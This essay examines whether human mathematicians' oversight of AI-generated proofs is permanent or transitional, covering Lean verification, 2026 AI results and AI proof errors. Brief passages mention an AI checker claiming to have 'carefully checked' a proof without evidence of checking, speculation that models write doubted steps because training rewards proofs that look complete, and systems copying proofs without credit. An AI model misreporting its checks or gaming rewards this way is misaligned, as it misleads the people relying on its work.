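# Human Oversight of AI in Mathematics: Is the Mathematician's Role Permanent or Transitional?

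## How mathematics is checked, and what AI now does in it

Human oversight of AI in mathematics means that people direct, check, interpret, and accept or reject the mathematics AI produces. It became a pressing subject in 2026, when AI systems began to prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Using Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. For 2026 she counted 13, all solved with AI, though these include a candidate theory in physics as well as theorems. People chose most of those problems and vouched for the answers. Whether they continue to do so depends a good deal on what checking a proof requires.

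### Theorems, proofs and referees

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that someone has proposed, usually with reasons to believe it, but nobody has proved. Once proved, it is a theorem. A proof is a chain of reasoning from axioms (basic assumptions) and earlier theorems to the statement, with each step following logically from those before it. No amount of other evidence can make a conjecture a theorem. Computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in the first 12 trillion relevant cases, as Pagel notes, but it was still a conjecture. Expert opinion is not proof either. Mathematicians expected Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, to be true, but after 80 years an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

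Nearly all the proofs that mathematicians write are informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose for expert readers and leave out the routine steps. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because if the numbers are 2a and 2b, their sum is 2(a + b). A reader fills in the missing algebra without noticing. In a research paper, the words "by a standard argument" may replace a page of calculation, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether the argument applies.

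Journals rely on referees to do that reading. An editor sends the paper to one or more experts, normally unpaid and anonymous, who advise on whether the result is new, interesting and correct. This takes months, and can take years for a long paper. No general rule sets how much of the proof a referee must check, and practice varies between journals and referees. Few referees verify every line. More often they follow the overall plan, try the main claims on familiar examples, slow down where the argument is new or suspiciously easy, and take much of the routine calculation on trust. Publication is therefore weaker evidence that a result is correct than outsiders tend to assume, and some errors are found only later, when other mathematicians try to use the result.

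Referees could not fully check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Hales announced the proof in 1998, and it depended on a great deal of computer calculation. A panel of twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct, but they could not certify all of the calculations.

### How a language model writes a proof

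A large language model is a program that uses the text so far to compute the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. To write a proof, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process thousands of times. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of text, including mathematics. They then train it on problems whose answers they can grade, adjusting it to make the kinds of output that led to correct answers more likely. Current models usually generate lengthy trial reasoning, with false starts and corrections, before giving a final answer. The resulting proof is often correct, but word-by-word prediction doesn't include a check that each line follows from the one before, and wrong steps are written as fluently as correct ones.

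Early theorem-proving programs had the opposite problem. The Logic Theorist, written in the 1950s by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, worked in symbolic logic, where explicit rules govern each step. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) recounts that the number of possible paths grew exponentially as proofs became more complex, which made exhaustive search hopeless. A language model avoids exhaustive search by proposing steps that are likely to be useful.

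On hard problems, developers now usually run the model as an agent that can search the literature and execute code as well as write text, and they may run many agents at once. Pagel compares the process to the work of a research team, with the agents proposing a strategy, breaking the problem into smaller claims and working on each one, while some compare progress and abandon dead ends.

An informal proof from such a system still needs a reader to check it. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions that specialists wrote to test AI. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on problems like these is "hard to establish without expert review".

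### Formal proof, Lean and autoformalization

A formal proof is written in a logical language so that a program can check every step. Hales turned to this method after his experience with the referees. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Lean is both a language for writing formal proofs and a program for checking them. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. In Lean, the fact about even numbers looks like this.

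```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines, up to the sign `:=`, are the statement that if m is twice some whole number a, and n is twice some whole number b, then m + n is twice some whole number c. The rest is the proof, which takes the numbers a and b and uses a + b as the required c. The word `omega` calls a routine that does the remaining arithmetic.

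Nobody has to trust `omega`, because Lean passes the detailed argument it produces to the kernel, the small part of the program that decides whether a formal proof is valid. A fault in `omega` might stop a correct proof from being accepted, but it could not get an invalid one past a sound kernel. Since the kernel is itself software, Lean's developers also urge people to run important proofs through separately written checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains.

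Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, reviewed by human experts. Hales puts it at nearly 300,000 theorems, more than 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from over 700 contributors. Anyone writing a new proof can cite what is already there, so each addition makes the next project easier. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) illustrates this with a workshop on the prime number theorem. Mathlib also holds formal statements that nobody had proved when they were added. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of the project they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

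For most of Lean's history, the obstacle to formal proof was labour, because a person had to translate each informal proof by hand. Autoformalization uses AI to do this translation. According to Hales's chronology, the company Math Inc. still needed people in September 2025 to step in whenever its system got stuck on the prime number theorem. In March 2026 the company autoformalized the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. On 4 September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that AI had generated in 11 days, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took 20 work-years. Formal proofs used to be exceptional projects, but mathematicians may now reasonably expect a new result to come with a formal proof.

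### What AI had proved by early December 2026

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Several of the results below concern two others, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

The Navier–Stokes problem needs some care, because the institute accepts a proof of any one of four different statements. The equations describe the velocity u of a fluid:

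∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f,  with ∇·u = 0

Here p is the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force. Statement A is that when f = 0, every suitably smooth starting flow in unbounded space stays smooth forever. Statement C is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth f in unbounded space, no smooth solution of finite energy lasts for all time. B and D are the counterparts of A and C for a flow that repeats periodically in space.

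- 8 September, Navier–Stokes with a force. An internal OpenAI system proved statements C and D. A fluid at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unbounded speed in finite time while its energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calls C and D the versions that amount to a disproof, which is slightly loose, since A and B concern a fluid with no force on it and the result left both open. The staff chose the problem after hearing rumours of a rival solution. They gave different versions to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems when a related question about frictionless fluids fell, and used another AI tool to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, and the Lean formalization took 17 more. Both OpenAI and its rivals relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis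 Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

- 6 October, OpenAI's mass release. The company published 722 papers on 372 open problems, having posed about 4,000 to its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%; within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. One paper shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. People did little of the mathematics. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported, and the average one used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computation, by the estimate in OpenAI's *Sharing AI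 progress in mathematics*. The staff took advice from an independent group of mathematicians on how to publish.

- 20 November, the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis places all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function on the line with real part exactly 1/2. The gain over October is large: for the count of primes below 10^16, the possible error shrinks from roughly 10^14 to roughly 10^8, leaving out smaller factors. Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months, in contrast to October's single prompts, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relates. By his own account he steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'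 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He published 17 million lines of Lean and no readable paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

- Also in November, two more. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force at all, a stronger result than September's. On 24 November OpenAI announced a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. Pagel lists both.

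### The work left to people

Human involvement in finding these proofs ranged from months of expert guidance to a single prompt, and human involvement in checking them also varied. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean certificates for only 42% of the October results, so a sceptic had to read the argument for about 216 problems. At a month per problem, one referee would need 18 years to check these results from a single day's release. OpenAI has promised more formalizations, so the backlog may shrink quickly. Even when a proof has a certificate, someone has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, which Quanta Magazine describes as the part of verification that people must still do.

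Someone also has to answer for the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that when the company published ten earlier results in August, its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. The paper attributes the arguments to the system.

People still do part of the work of mathematics, but researchers disagree about how long they will be needed. After the September result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth", a remark that opens Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). His claim is about proving theorems, not the other tasks. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect society to need mathematicians even if human participation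 in research stops making much difference, because someone must formulate and rank the questions and keep mathematics alive as part of human culture. Yet they allow that AI may eventually become better at choosing questions too.

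## What "permanent" and "transitional" mean here

People who argue about the future of mathematicians often have different tasks in mind. Scott Aaronson's remark that mathematicians had been dethroned was about finding proofs, while Etingof and Gerovitch mostly mean ranking questions and maintaining a culture, so both views could be right. Splitting oversight into separate tasks and defining exactly what it means for a task to stay human helps show where people disagree.

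### Five tasks

Oversight comes down to five tasks, and OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations involved all of them.

1. Choosing the question. OpenAI's staff picked Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours of a rival solution.
2. Fixing the statement. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements, and a version in Lean also has to pin down what "smooth" and "finite energy" mean.
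3. Checking the proof. Lean's kernel did this, once a formalization existed.
4. Understanding the proof and explaining it. A week after the release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, guessed that nobody had yet read and understood the 166 pages.
5. Answering for its acceptance. Somebody tells other mathematicians that they can build on the result, and takes the blame if it is wrong.

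*Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Koberda, 2026) gives a longer list of what mathematicians do, including rejecting bad suggestions and knowing when to call in an outside expert, but most of it fits under these five tasks. The five exclude finding the proof because that is the work people oversee. Aaronson's remark about dethroned theorem provers, taken strictly, therefore doesn't apply to any of them.

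Until recently, one person usually did several of these tasks at once. A referee who works through a proof line by line tends to understand it by the end. A Lean certificate verifies the proof without helping anyone understand it, so it now matters which task is meant.

### Needing people and keeping people

A transitional necessity is a task that needs people only until machines do it as reliably as people do. Najib Idrissi, who uses language models heavily in his research in Paris, describes one. In October 2026 he found that the models "still need considerable supervision". He explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. If a later model made mistakes no more often than Idrissi does, he would no longer have this reason to read its arguments.

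A structural requirement is a task that would need people even if the machine never made a mistake. The Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman thinks that deciding which mathematics is worth doing is such a task. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) writes that AI can help to explore and evaluate but "cannot decide what matters to *us*", a point he calls categorical. In his view, a better machine would not change this, because the question is about people and what they value. Even a machine that could predict very accurately what mathematicians will find interesting would not be making the choice itself.

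Permanence by choice means that people keep a task because they value doing it, although a machine could do it.

"This task needs people" and "people should keep this task" are therefore different claims, and either can be true without the other. Translating proofs into Lean by hand needed people, but few would want to keep the task. In *The path to a superhuman AI mathematician* (2025), Mols reported that the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora said in September 2025 that people still did this work but that "very soon this will be done by AI". Six months later AI formalized the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof. In chess, by contrast, nobody needs a person to find a good move, and machines have been much better at it for 25 years, yet Arora points out that the game is more popular than ever. In *Mathematicians’ New Best Friend?*, Skuse quotes his conclusion that people will like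 doing mathematics in the same way.

The two claims also require different evidence. A machine's error rate is evidence about whether a task needs people, but not about whether people should keep doing it. Juhász makes a related distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve the human ability to understand mathematics but sees no case for preserving unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

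Writers often move from a claim about current AI to a claim about a permanent human role. *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* (July 2026) argues that proof assistants will not replace mathematicians because a person plans the overall proof and divides it into smaller claims. The paper attributes this need for a person to deduction itself, but it came from the limits of the software at the time. By October, most of OpenAI's new results came from a single prompt, with no human plan. In *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Moradifam (2026) leaves responsibility for correctness with human researchers because language models don't reliably keep track of an argument's overall logic. That is a good reason today, but it would no longer apply to a more reliable model. His other claim, that AI does not by itself settle what mathematicians should regard as deep or interesting, doesn't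 depend on the model's faults and might last longer.

A choice can also be worded as a necessity. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, insists that understanding a result, judging its value and standing behind its correctness have to "remain human", whatever AI comes to do. It defends this mostly by saying that it keeps the subject valuable to society and attractive to students, which are reasons for choosing to keep the tasks.

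### A prover that never errs

One way to sort these claims is to imagine a prover that never errs and ask what it leaves for a person to do.

Such a prover already exists in theory. Given a fixed set of axioms and rules, a program can work through every possible proof in order and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that the search may never end for a statement with no proof. The program would also be far too slow to prove anything interesting. In *A beginning for mathematics*, the number theorist Daniel Litt (2026) argues that mathematics would be trivial to automate if its goal were to prove theorems, since a computer or a monkey could work through the axioms without attending to what anything meant.

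So the imaginary prover has to be fast as well. Given a precise statement, it always promptly returns a valid proof, a valid disproof, or nothing. We also assume that people know it behaves this way, which is a large assumption because in real life they would have to learn it from a track record or from a checker they already trusted.

The thought experiment is now less remote. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts being asked at a dinner on 19 November 2026 whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. He advised against being sure of such things, and the next morning he woke to news of a proof.

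A machine that is perfect at proving theorems might still be poor at everything else. Litt therefore imagines a stronger machine that also understands its results, writes beautiful explanations, has a good sense of what people find interesting and asks fundamental questions of its own. A task counts as a structural requirement only if it would still need people when this stronger machine exists.

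| Task | Left for people by a bare prover that never errs | Left for people by a machine that is excellent at all five |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | All of it | Deciding what people care about, if Braverman is right |
| Fixing the statement | All of it | Telling the machine what they want, and recognizing it |
| Checking the proof | Nothing | Nothing |
| Understanding and explaining | All of it | Understanding, but not explaining |
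| Answering for acceptance | Most of it | Disputed |

Checking is the only task that the bare prover removes. Someone must still fix the statement, for example. Suppose a person curious about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, types "every positive even number is the sum of two primes". The prover answers that this is false, because the smallest sum of two primes is 2 + 2 = 4, so 2 is a counterexample. This is correct but doesn't help with the conjecture. A more capable machine would guess the intended statement and ask whether the guess was right. Only the person can confirm it, though that may take just a few seconds and no longer require an expert.

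A machine can take over explaining, but it can't do a person's understanding for them. Litt answers his own question by saying that people would still be necessary, since the machine's answers would not in themselves produce human understanding. In *Mathematics in the Age of Machines*, Bryan Wang worries that people might fail to understand. Wang imagines an AI that beats people at every thinking task and compares those people to ancient Egyptians with an oracle who knows all of modern science. The Egyptians would hardly know what to ask her, and her explanations might take longer than a lifetime to absorb. This seems too pessimistic, since a machine that was better at explaining would also be better at finding what its listeners could follow. Wang is more convincing in saying that people who merely carried out the oracle's instructions would learn no science by doing so.

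### The argument that the role will end

Most claims that the human role is temporary rest on some version of this argument.

1. People have a role in overseeing mathematics only because machines make mistakes.
2. Machines are making fewer mistakes, and will in time make no more than people do.
3. So the human role will end.

Premise 2 has the better evidence. Litt recalls that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers three years ago, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year ago, and now settle major open questions unaided. The premise also requires only that machines catch up with people, not that they be perfect. W. T. Gowers, a Fields medallist, gave it some support in his contribution to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), where he thought it unlikely that anyone could name something people do that current models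 could not do even in principle. Any remaining human advantage would be in efficiency, and that advantage could shrink.

A falling error rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. OpenAI withdrew or repaired 17 proofs within days of its mass release in October. If the rate of such faults fell to a tenth while the number of papers rose tenfold, there would still be about 17 to find. The referee's job ends only when a machine can find those 17 at least as well as the referee would.

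Premise 1 is the one this side must defend, particularly the word "only". The premise is plausible for checking proofs but much less so for the other four tasks. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* disputes it, saying that the idea of machines replacing mathematicians depends on a mistaken belief that the main purpose of mathematics is to prove theorems.

### The argument that part of it will last

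The opposing argument starts from the tasks that remain.

1. Some oversight tasks are not the correction of machines' mistakes.
2. Fewer mistakes reduce only the need to correct mistakes.
3. So fewer mistakes will not remove those tasks.

The argument here depends on premise 1, and anyone who relies on that premise has to name the task. Even then, it follows only that fewer errors won't remove the task, and something else might. Choosing questions, for example, isn't error correction, but a machine could become better at it, as Etingof and Gerovitch concede. Calling a task permanent also requires the premise that a person must do it however good the machine is. Braverman offers such a premise for choosing questions, and Litt offers one for understanding.

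Both depend on a purpose. Litt says that there will be more need for mathematicians than ever "if we value human understanding". Someone who mainly wants to know which statements are true can reject that condition. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who comes close to doing so. He says that, insofar as mathematics is valuable for finding truths whether or not people can understand them, those who believe such truths exist independently of us should welcome machines that generate and confirm them. A structural requirement can thus be strict and still rest on a choice, since people have to do the understanding themselves only if they want to understand mathematics.

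Some writers avoid the problem by how they define mathematics. Wang defines it as a human process of building and understanding models, and *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) considers it dead once no humans are doing it. These definitions make the human role permanent only by excluding what machines produce alone. An engineer who needs a theorem can still use the machine's output, whatever it is called. The definitions would persuade only someone who already cared about the human activity.

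### Where five positions fall

Arora comes close to claiming that all the tasks are transitional. He defines a superhuman AI mathematician as one that "can prove more theorems than humans have". Taken literally, a program that prints 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on would eventually qualify. He must mean theorems worth having, so his definition also involves choosing which questions to work on.

Arora expects such a machine because of a training loop. In the usual method, a model attempts a large bank of problems, people mark which solutions are correct, and developers use the correct ones to improve the model. According to Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, Arora expects proof assistants to replace the human markers. The model can then practise on new problems without waiting for people to check its work, which is his answer to the objection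 that AI can't get beyond its human-made training data. In *Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, Arora also questions whether Gödel's theorem is an obstacle. The theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided, and it limits a person working from the same axioms just as much.

The loop is strong evidence about proving and checking, where Lean can verify the work. No comparable program can test whether a question was worth asking. Arora nevertheless guesses that good conjectures are "the stuff AI will be good at", because what people thought would be hard for AI has often turned out to be easy. He may be right, but the loop doesn't support his guess. Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa, who shared a panel with him in 2025, objected that people end up out of the loop only if they choose to leave it. So even if the argument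 for transition shows that nobody needs them there, it doesn't show that they will leave.

Aaronson agrees with Arora about proofs. He doesn't expect that he will "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it", and says that if he does prove one, it will be for enjoyment or edification, which is permanence by choice. He is less settled about understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that if the relevant mathematicians understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, but adds that the reason doesn't hold for anyone happy to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. So he doesn't treat human understanding as a structural requirement for getting results.

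Helmut Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, gives evidence for a transitional necessity, although he sounds like the firmest believer in permanence. In *The Mathematician Leads*, Hofer (2026) keeps people responsible for "the agenda, the standards of evidence", the decision to pursue or drop a direction, and the final claims, which covers at least three of the five tasks. But his evidence is his experience of correcting present models, and he wants researchers to retest their working rules whenever the model changes. His claim about responsibility may well be structural, but it would need an argument that doesn't rely on the model's faults.

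Etingof and Gerovitch treat choosing questions as human work that AI may eventually do better, but they call the cultural side of mathematics "irreducibly human" and say it needs mathematicians as interpreters and communicators. The machine in the table's last column could do much of the communicating, so their claim is strongest for the part of that culture that consists of people understanding and caring about mathematics.

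Koberda means his argument to hold even if AI enters every domain. He allows that machines may eventually surpass people at judgment, synthesis and curation, but calls his point "normative rather than competitive": if human expertise and a living mathematical culture are worth preserving, people must keep using these abilities, however good machines become at them. Apart from a separate argument that independent experts make society safer, his case is for permanence by choice, and he is unusually open about that. Improvements in AI could not refute that case. But he still has to persuade people who don't already share his values, including those who would pay for the training, and listing machines' mistakes won't help him do that.

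## How AI proofs go wrong by resemblance

How long people will be needed to check proofs depends on the mistakes machines make. The most important mistakes are those a competent reader is likely to miss. Many of these are pattern-matching errors, steps that look like a valid argument seen before but fail in the current proof because a condition is not met.

### What counts as a pattern-matching error

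The infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … is about 0.693. If a proof rearranges it so that two positive terms come before each negative one, as in 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, the sum becomes about 1.04, even though each term still appears exactly once. The rule taught at school that the order of addition doesn't matter holds for finite sums but not for all infinite ones.

The school rule holds for finite sums, and for infinite sums whose total stays finite when every minus sign becomes a plus. Here 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so the rule doesn't apply, even though the arithmetic is correct.

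The same proof could go wrong in other ways.

| Error | How it might appear in this proof | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching error | Reordering the terms as if the sum were finite | Knowing the rule's condition and testing it here |
| Slip of calculation | Writing 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/3, when it is 5/6 | Redoing the arithmetic |
| Invented citation | Crediting the step to a theorem that doesn't exist, or to a paper that doesn't contain it | Looking it up |
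| Gap | "By a standard argument, the order is irrelevant" | Asking for the argument |

Tan Bui-Thanh, an engineer at the University of Texas, describes two of these in *The AI Research Assistant* (2026). When Bui-Thanh used Claude and ChatGPT to study formulas for approximating integrals, one system made a slip, leaving the factorials out of a formula it presented as "fully correct". In a separate project, some of the references that AI suggested did not exist.

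The categories overlap. A proof can cite a real theorem accurately and still make a pattern-matching error by applying it where one of its conditions fails. A gap can also hide a pattern-matching error if the "standard argument" the writer had in mind doesn't work in this case. But unlike a pattern-matching error, which gives a wrong reason for a step, a gap may turn out to be harmless once someone fills it in.

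People make this error too. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem. His argument relied on factoring in an enlarged number system, and he assumed that factorization there was unique, as it is for ordinary whole numbers. Joseph Liouville objected that this needed proof, and Ernst Kummer had already found that it fails in some of the systems Lamé needed. The failure is easier to see in a simpler system, the whole numbers extended with √−5, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further.

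In a recent example, mathematicians caught this kind of mistake before publishing it. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors took about an hour to prove that every loop in a certain abstract space can shrink to a point. Because the problem for spheres looked similar, they then spent two or three hours trying to adapt the proof. When they looked for a counterexample instead, they found one immediately.

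### Why fluent writing hides it

Experienced mathematicians form an impression of a proof before checking its steps. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) calls this impression the proof's smell. People with poor mathematical judgement tend to write proofs with other visible faults, so a reader can often suspect a problem before finding the error. This connection between errors and visible faults is weaker in AI-generated proofs. Klowden and Tao explain that developers design the models to produce text as close as possible to correct human proofs, so an argument can look flawless and still contain an error as basic as claiming that all odd numbers are prime.

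Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of every 100 proofs submitted to a journal are wrong, that 24 of those 30 look suspicious, and that no correct proof does. An editor who sets the suspicious ones aside has 76 left, of which 6 (8%) are wrong. If only 3 of the 30 wrong proofs look suspicious, 97 are left, of which 27 (28%) are wrong. The editor's first filter now misses most of the wrong proofs, even though authors submit no more of them than before.

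Pattern-matching errors are easier to miss than most. Anyone who redoes a calculation can find a slip in it, but a misapplied rule looks familiar to readers because it is correct in nearly every other case. A hurried referee may then make the same mistake as the author.

AI checkers have a similar weakness. When Bui-Thanh asked one system to verify his students' proof, it replied, "I have carefully checked your proof, and it looks correct!" The proof was correct, but the reply was no evidence of checking, and he got a useful review only by asking for each step separately. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports a harder test on 94 attempted proofs of research problems, 59 of them wrong. A vote among 16 runs of a deliberately weak model caught only 36% of the wrong proofs when it was allowed to reject at most 5% of the correct ones. OSVerify, a checking program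 Liu helped build, caught 58% with the same model. It uses one agent to find possible errors and another to decide which are real.

### What the label leaves open

"Pattern-matching error" describes the finished step, not how the model produced it. The model may have reproduced a familiar sentence without representing the condition at all. It may have represented the condition but wrongly assessed whether it held. Or it may have had good internal grounds to doubt the step and written it anyway, because training rewarded proofs that looked complete. All three would produce the same sentence, so we can't tell from the sentence alone which happened.

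The label also doesn't imply that the error can't be fixed. Liu describes a problem about matroids (structures that generalize independence). Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes and another checks, tried the problem and confused closely related notions, such as integral and rational K-theory. These are two versions of the same algebraic tool that differ in what they can detect. Danus, a system that runs many agents like a research group, solved the problem in about five days. Liu, who worked on both systems, takes this as a sign that longer and more careful work can overcome such confusions. A single example is weak evidence, but it counts against treating the error as a fixed limit of language models, and so against using it to argue that human checkers will always be needed.

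### The evidence up to June 2026

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini model, on the 700 problems still marked open in an online database of Paul Erdős's questions. Aletheia's own checker, which works in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded those answers and set 12 aside as ambiguous. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the tally for the other 200.

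- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 (25%) were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't intended.
- 13 (6.5%) were correct and answered the intended question. Five of these appeared to be new, though three settled only part of a problem. In three more, Aletheia found its own proof of something already in the literature, and in the last five it located an existing solution.

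About two thirds of the gradable answers that the AI checker had let through were wrong. The tally puts all flawed proofs in one category, so the rate of pattern-matching errors can't be calculated from it. Resemblance did play a part in the 50 misdirected answers, because many of them confused two legitimate meanings of a technical term, such as "convolution". At the number 6, additive convolution combines values at pairs that add up to 6, such as 2 and 4, while Dirichlet convolution combines values at pairs that multiply to 6, such as 2 and 3. People share responsibility for these errors, since nobody had given Aletheia the database's conventions.

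*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives two reasons not to treat 13 out of 700 as a success rate of about 2%. The 13 include solutions Aletheia only looked up, and the 700 include problems that the database had wrongly marked as open.

AI systems have since done far more on Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* lists at least 57 results, up to the end of June 2026, with no significant human involvement and no comparable earlier work that anyone had found. In September, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported a stricter test, which gave five models 68 open problems with a budget of $300 each. The problems were chosen in advance for their interest and difficulty, and every solution had to be formally verified. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 13 out of 700, because the problems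 were harder and formal verification ruled out persuasive wrong proofs. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how many wrong proofs the models would have offered a human reader.

First Proof tested AI on questions whose answers were not on the internet. For the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten statements that had come up in their own research and whose proofs they hadn't published. Anyone could try them for a week. When the organizers tested public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable. Stronger systems did better. Experts accepted about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a majority of experts accepted six of Aletheia's solutions,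 though they split over one.

This round had no formal grading. The organizers learned that some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to vet, and that it could be hard to tell how much a person had guided the AI, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*.

The organizers ran the entire second round themselves. They chose ten new problems that several public models had failed to solve in 30 minutes, and gave them to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built around public models. In June, about 30 specialists graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two reported on every solution. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

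Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, counted a solution as a pass if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a passing solution. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best single system got six or seven basically right. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

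The second problem produced a clear pattern-matching error. A Möbius band is a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist. Richard Schwartz, who set the problem, had already proved that a smooth paper band of width 1 must be longer than √3, about 1.73, if it doesn't pass through itself. His theorem assumes that the paper bends but doesn't stretch. In the new problem, the strip is divided into triangles that must each change shape. The edge along the strip's border gets shorter and the other two get longer, so a triangle with sides 1, 1.12 and 1.12 might become one with sides 0.9, 1.2 and 1.2. The task was to prove that √3 is still the lower limit.

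Princeton's system, Momus, applied Schwartz's theorem. But the theorem covers maps that preserve lengths, and these maps don't, so the proof assumed most of what it had to prove. The conclusion happens to be true, so checking the final answer would not have exposed the mistake. A referee had to know what Schwartz had assumed. The run is a good example of the error but not a fair measure of Momus, because its developers found signs that timeouts had corrupted some of its calls, and the output labeled the solution as partial.

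The other three systems also relied on resemblance, but they solved the problem. They translated Schwartz's published proof into the new setting, in some places line by line and mostly without proper credit. Mathematicians often solve a problem by noticing that it looks like an old one. Unlike Momus, the three systems rebuilt the argument for maps that stretch.

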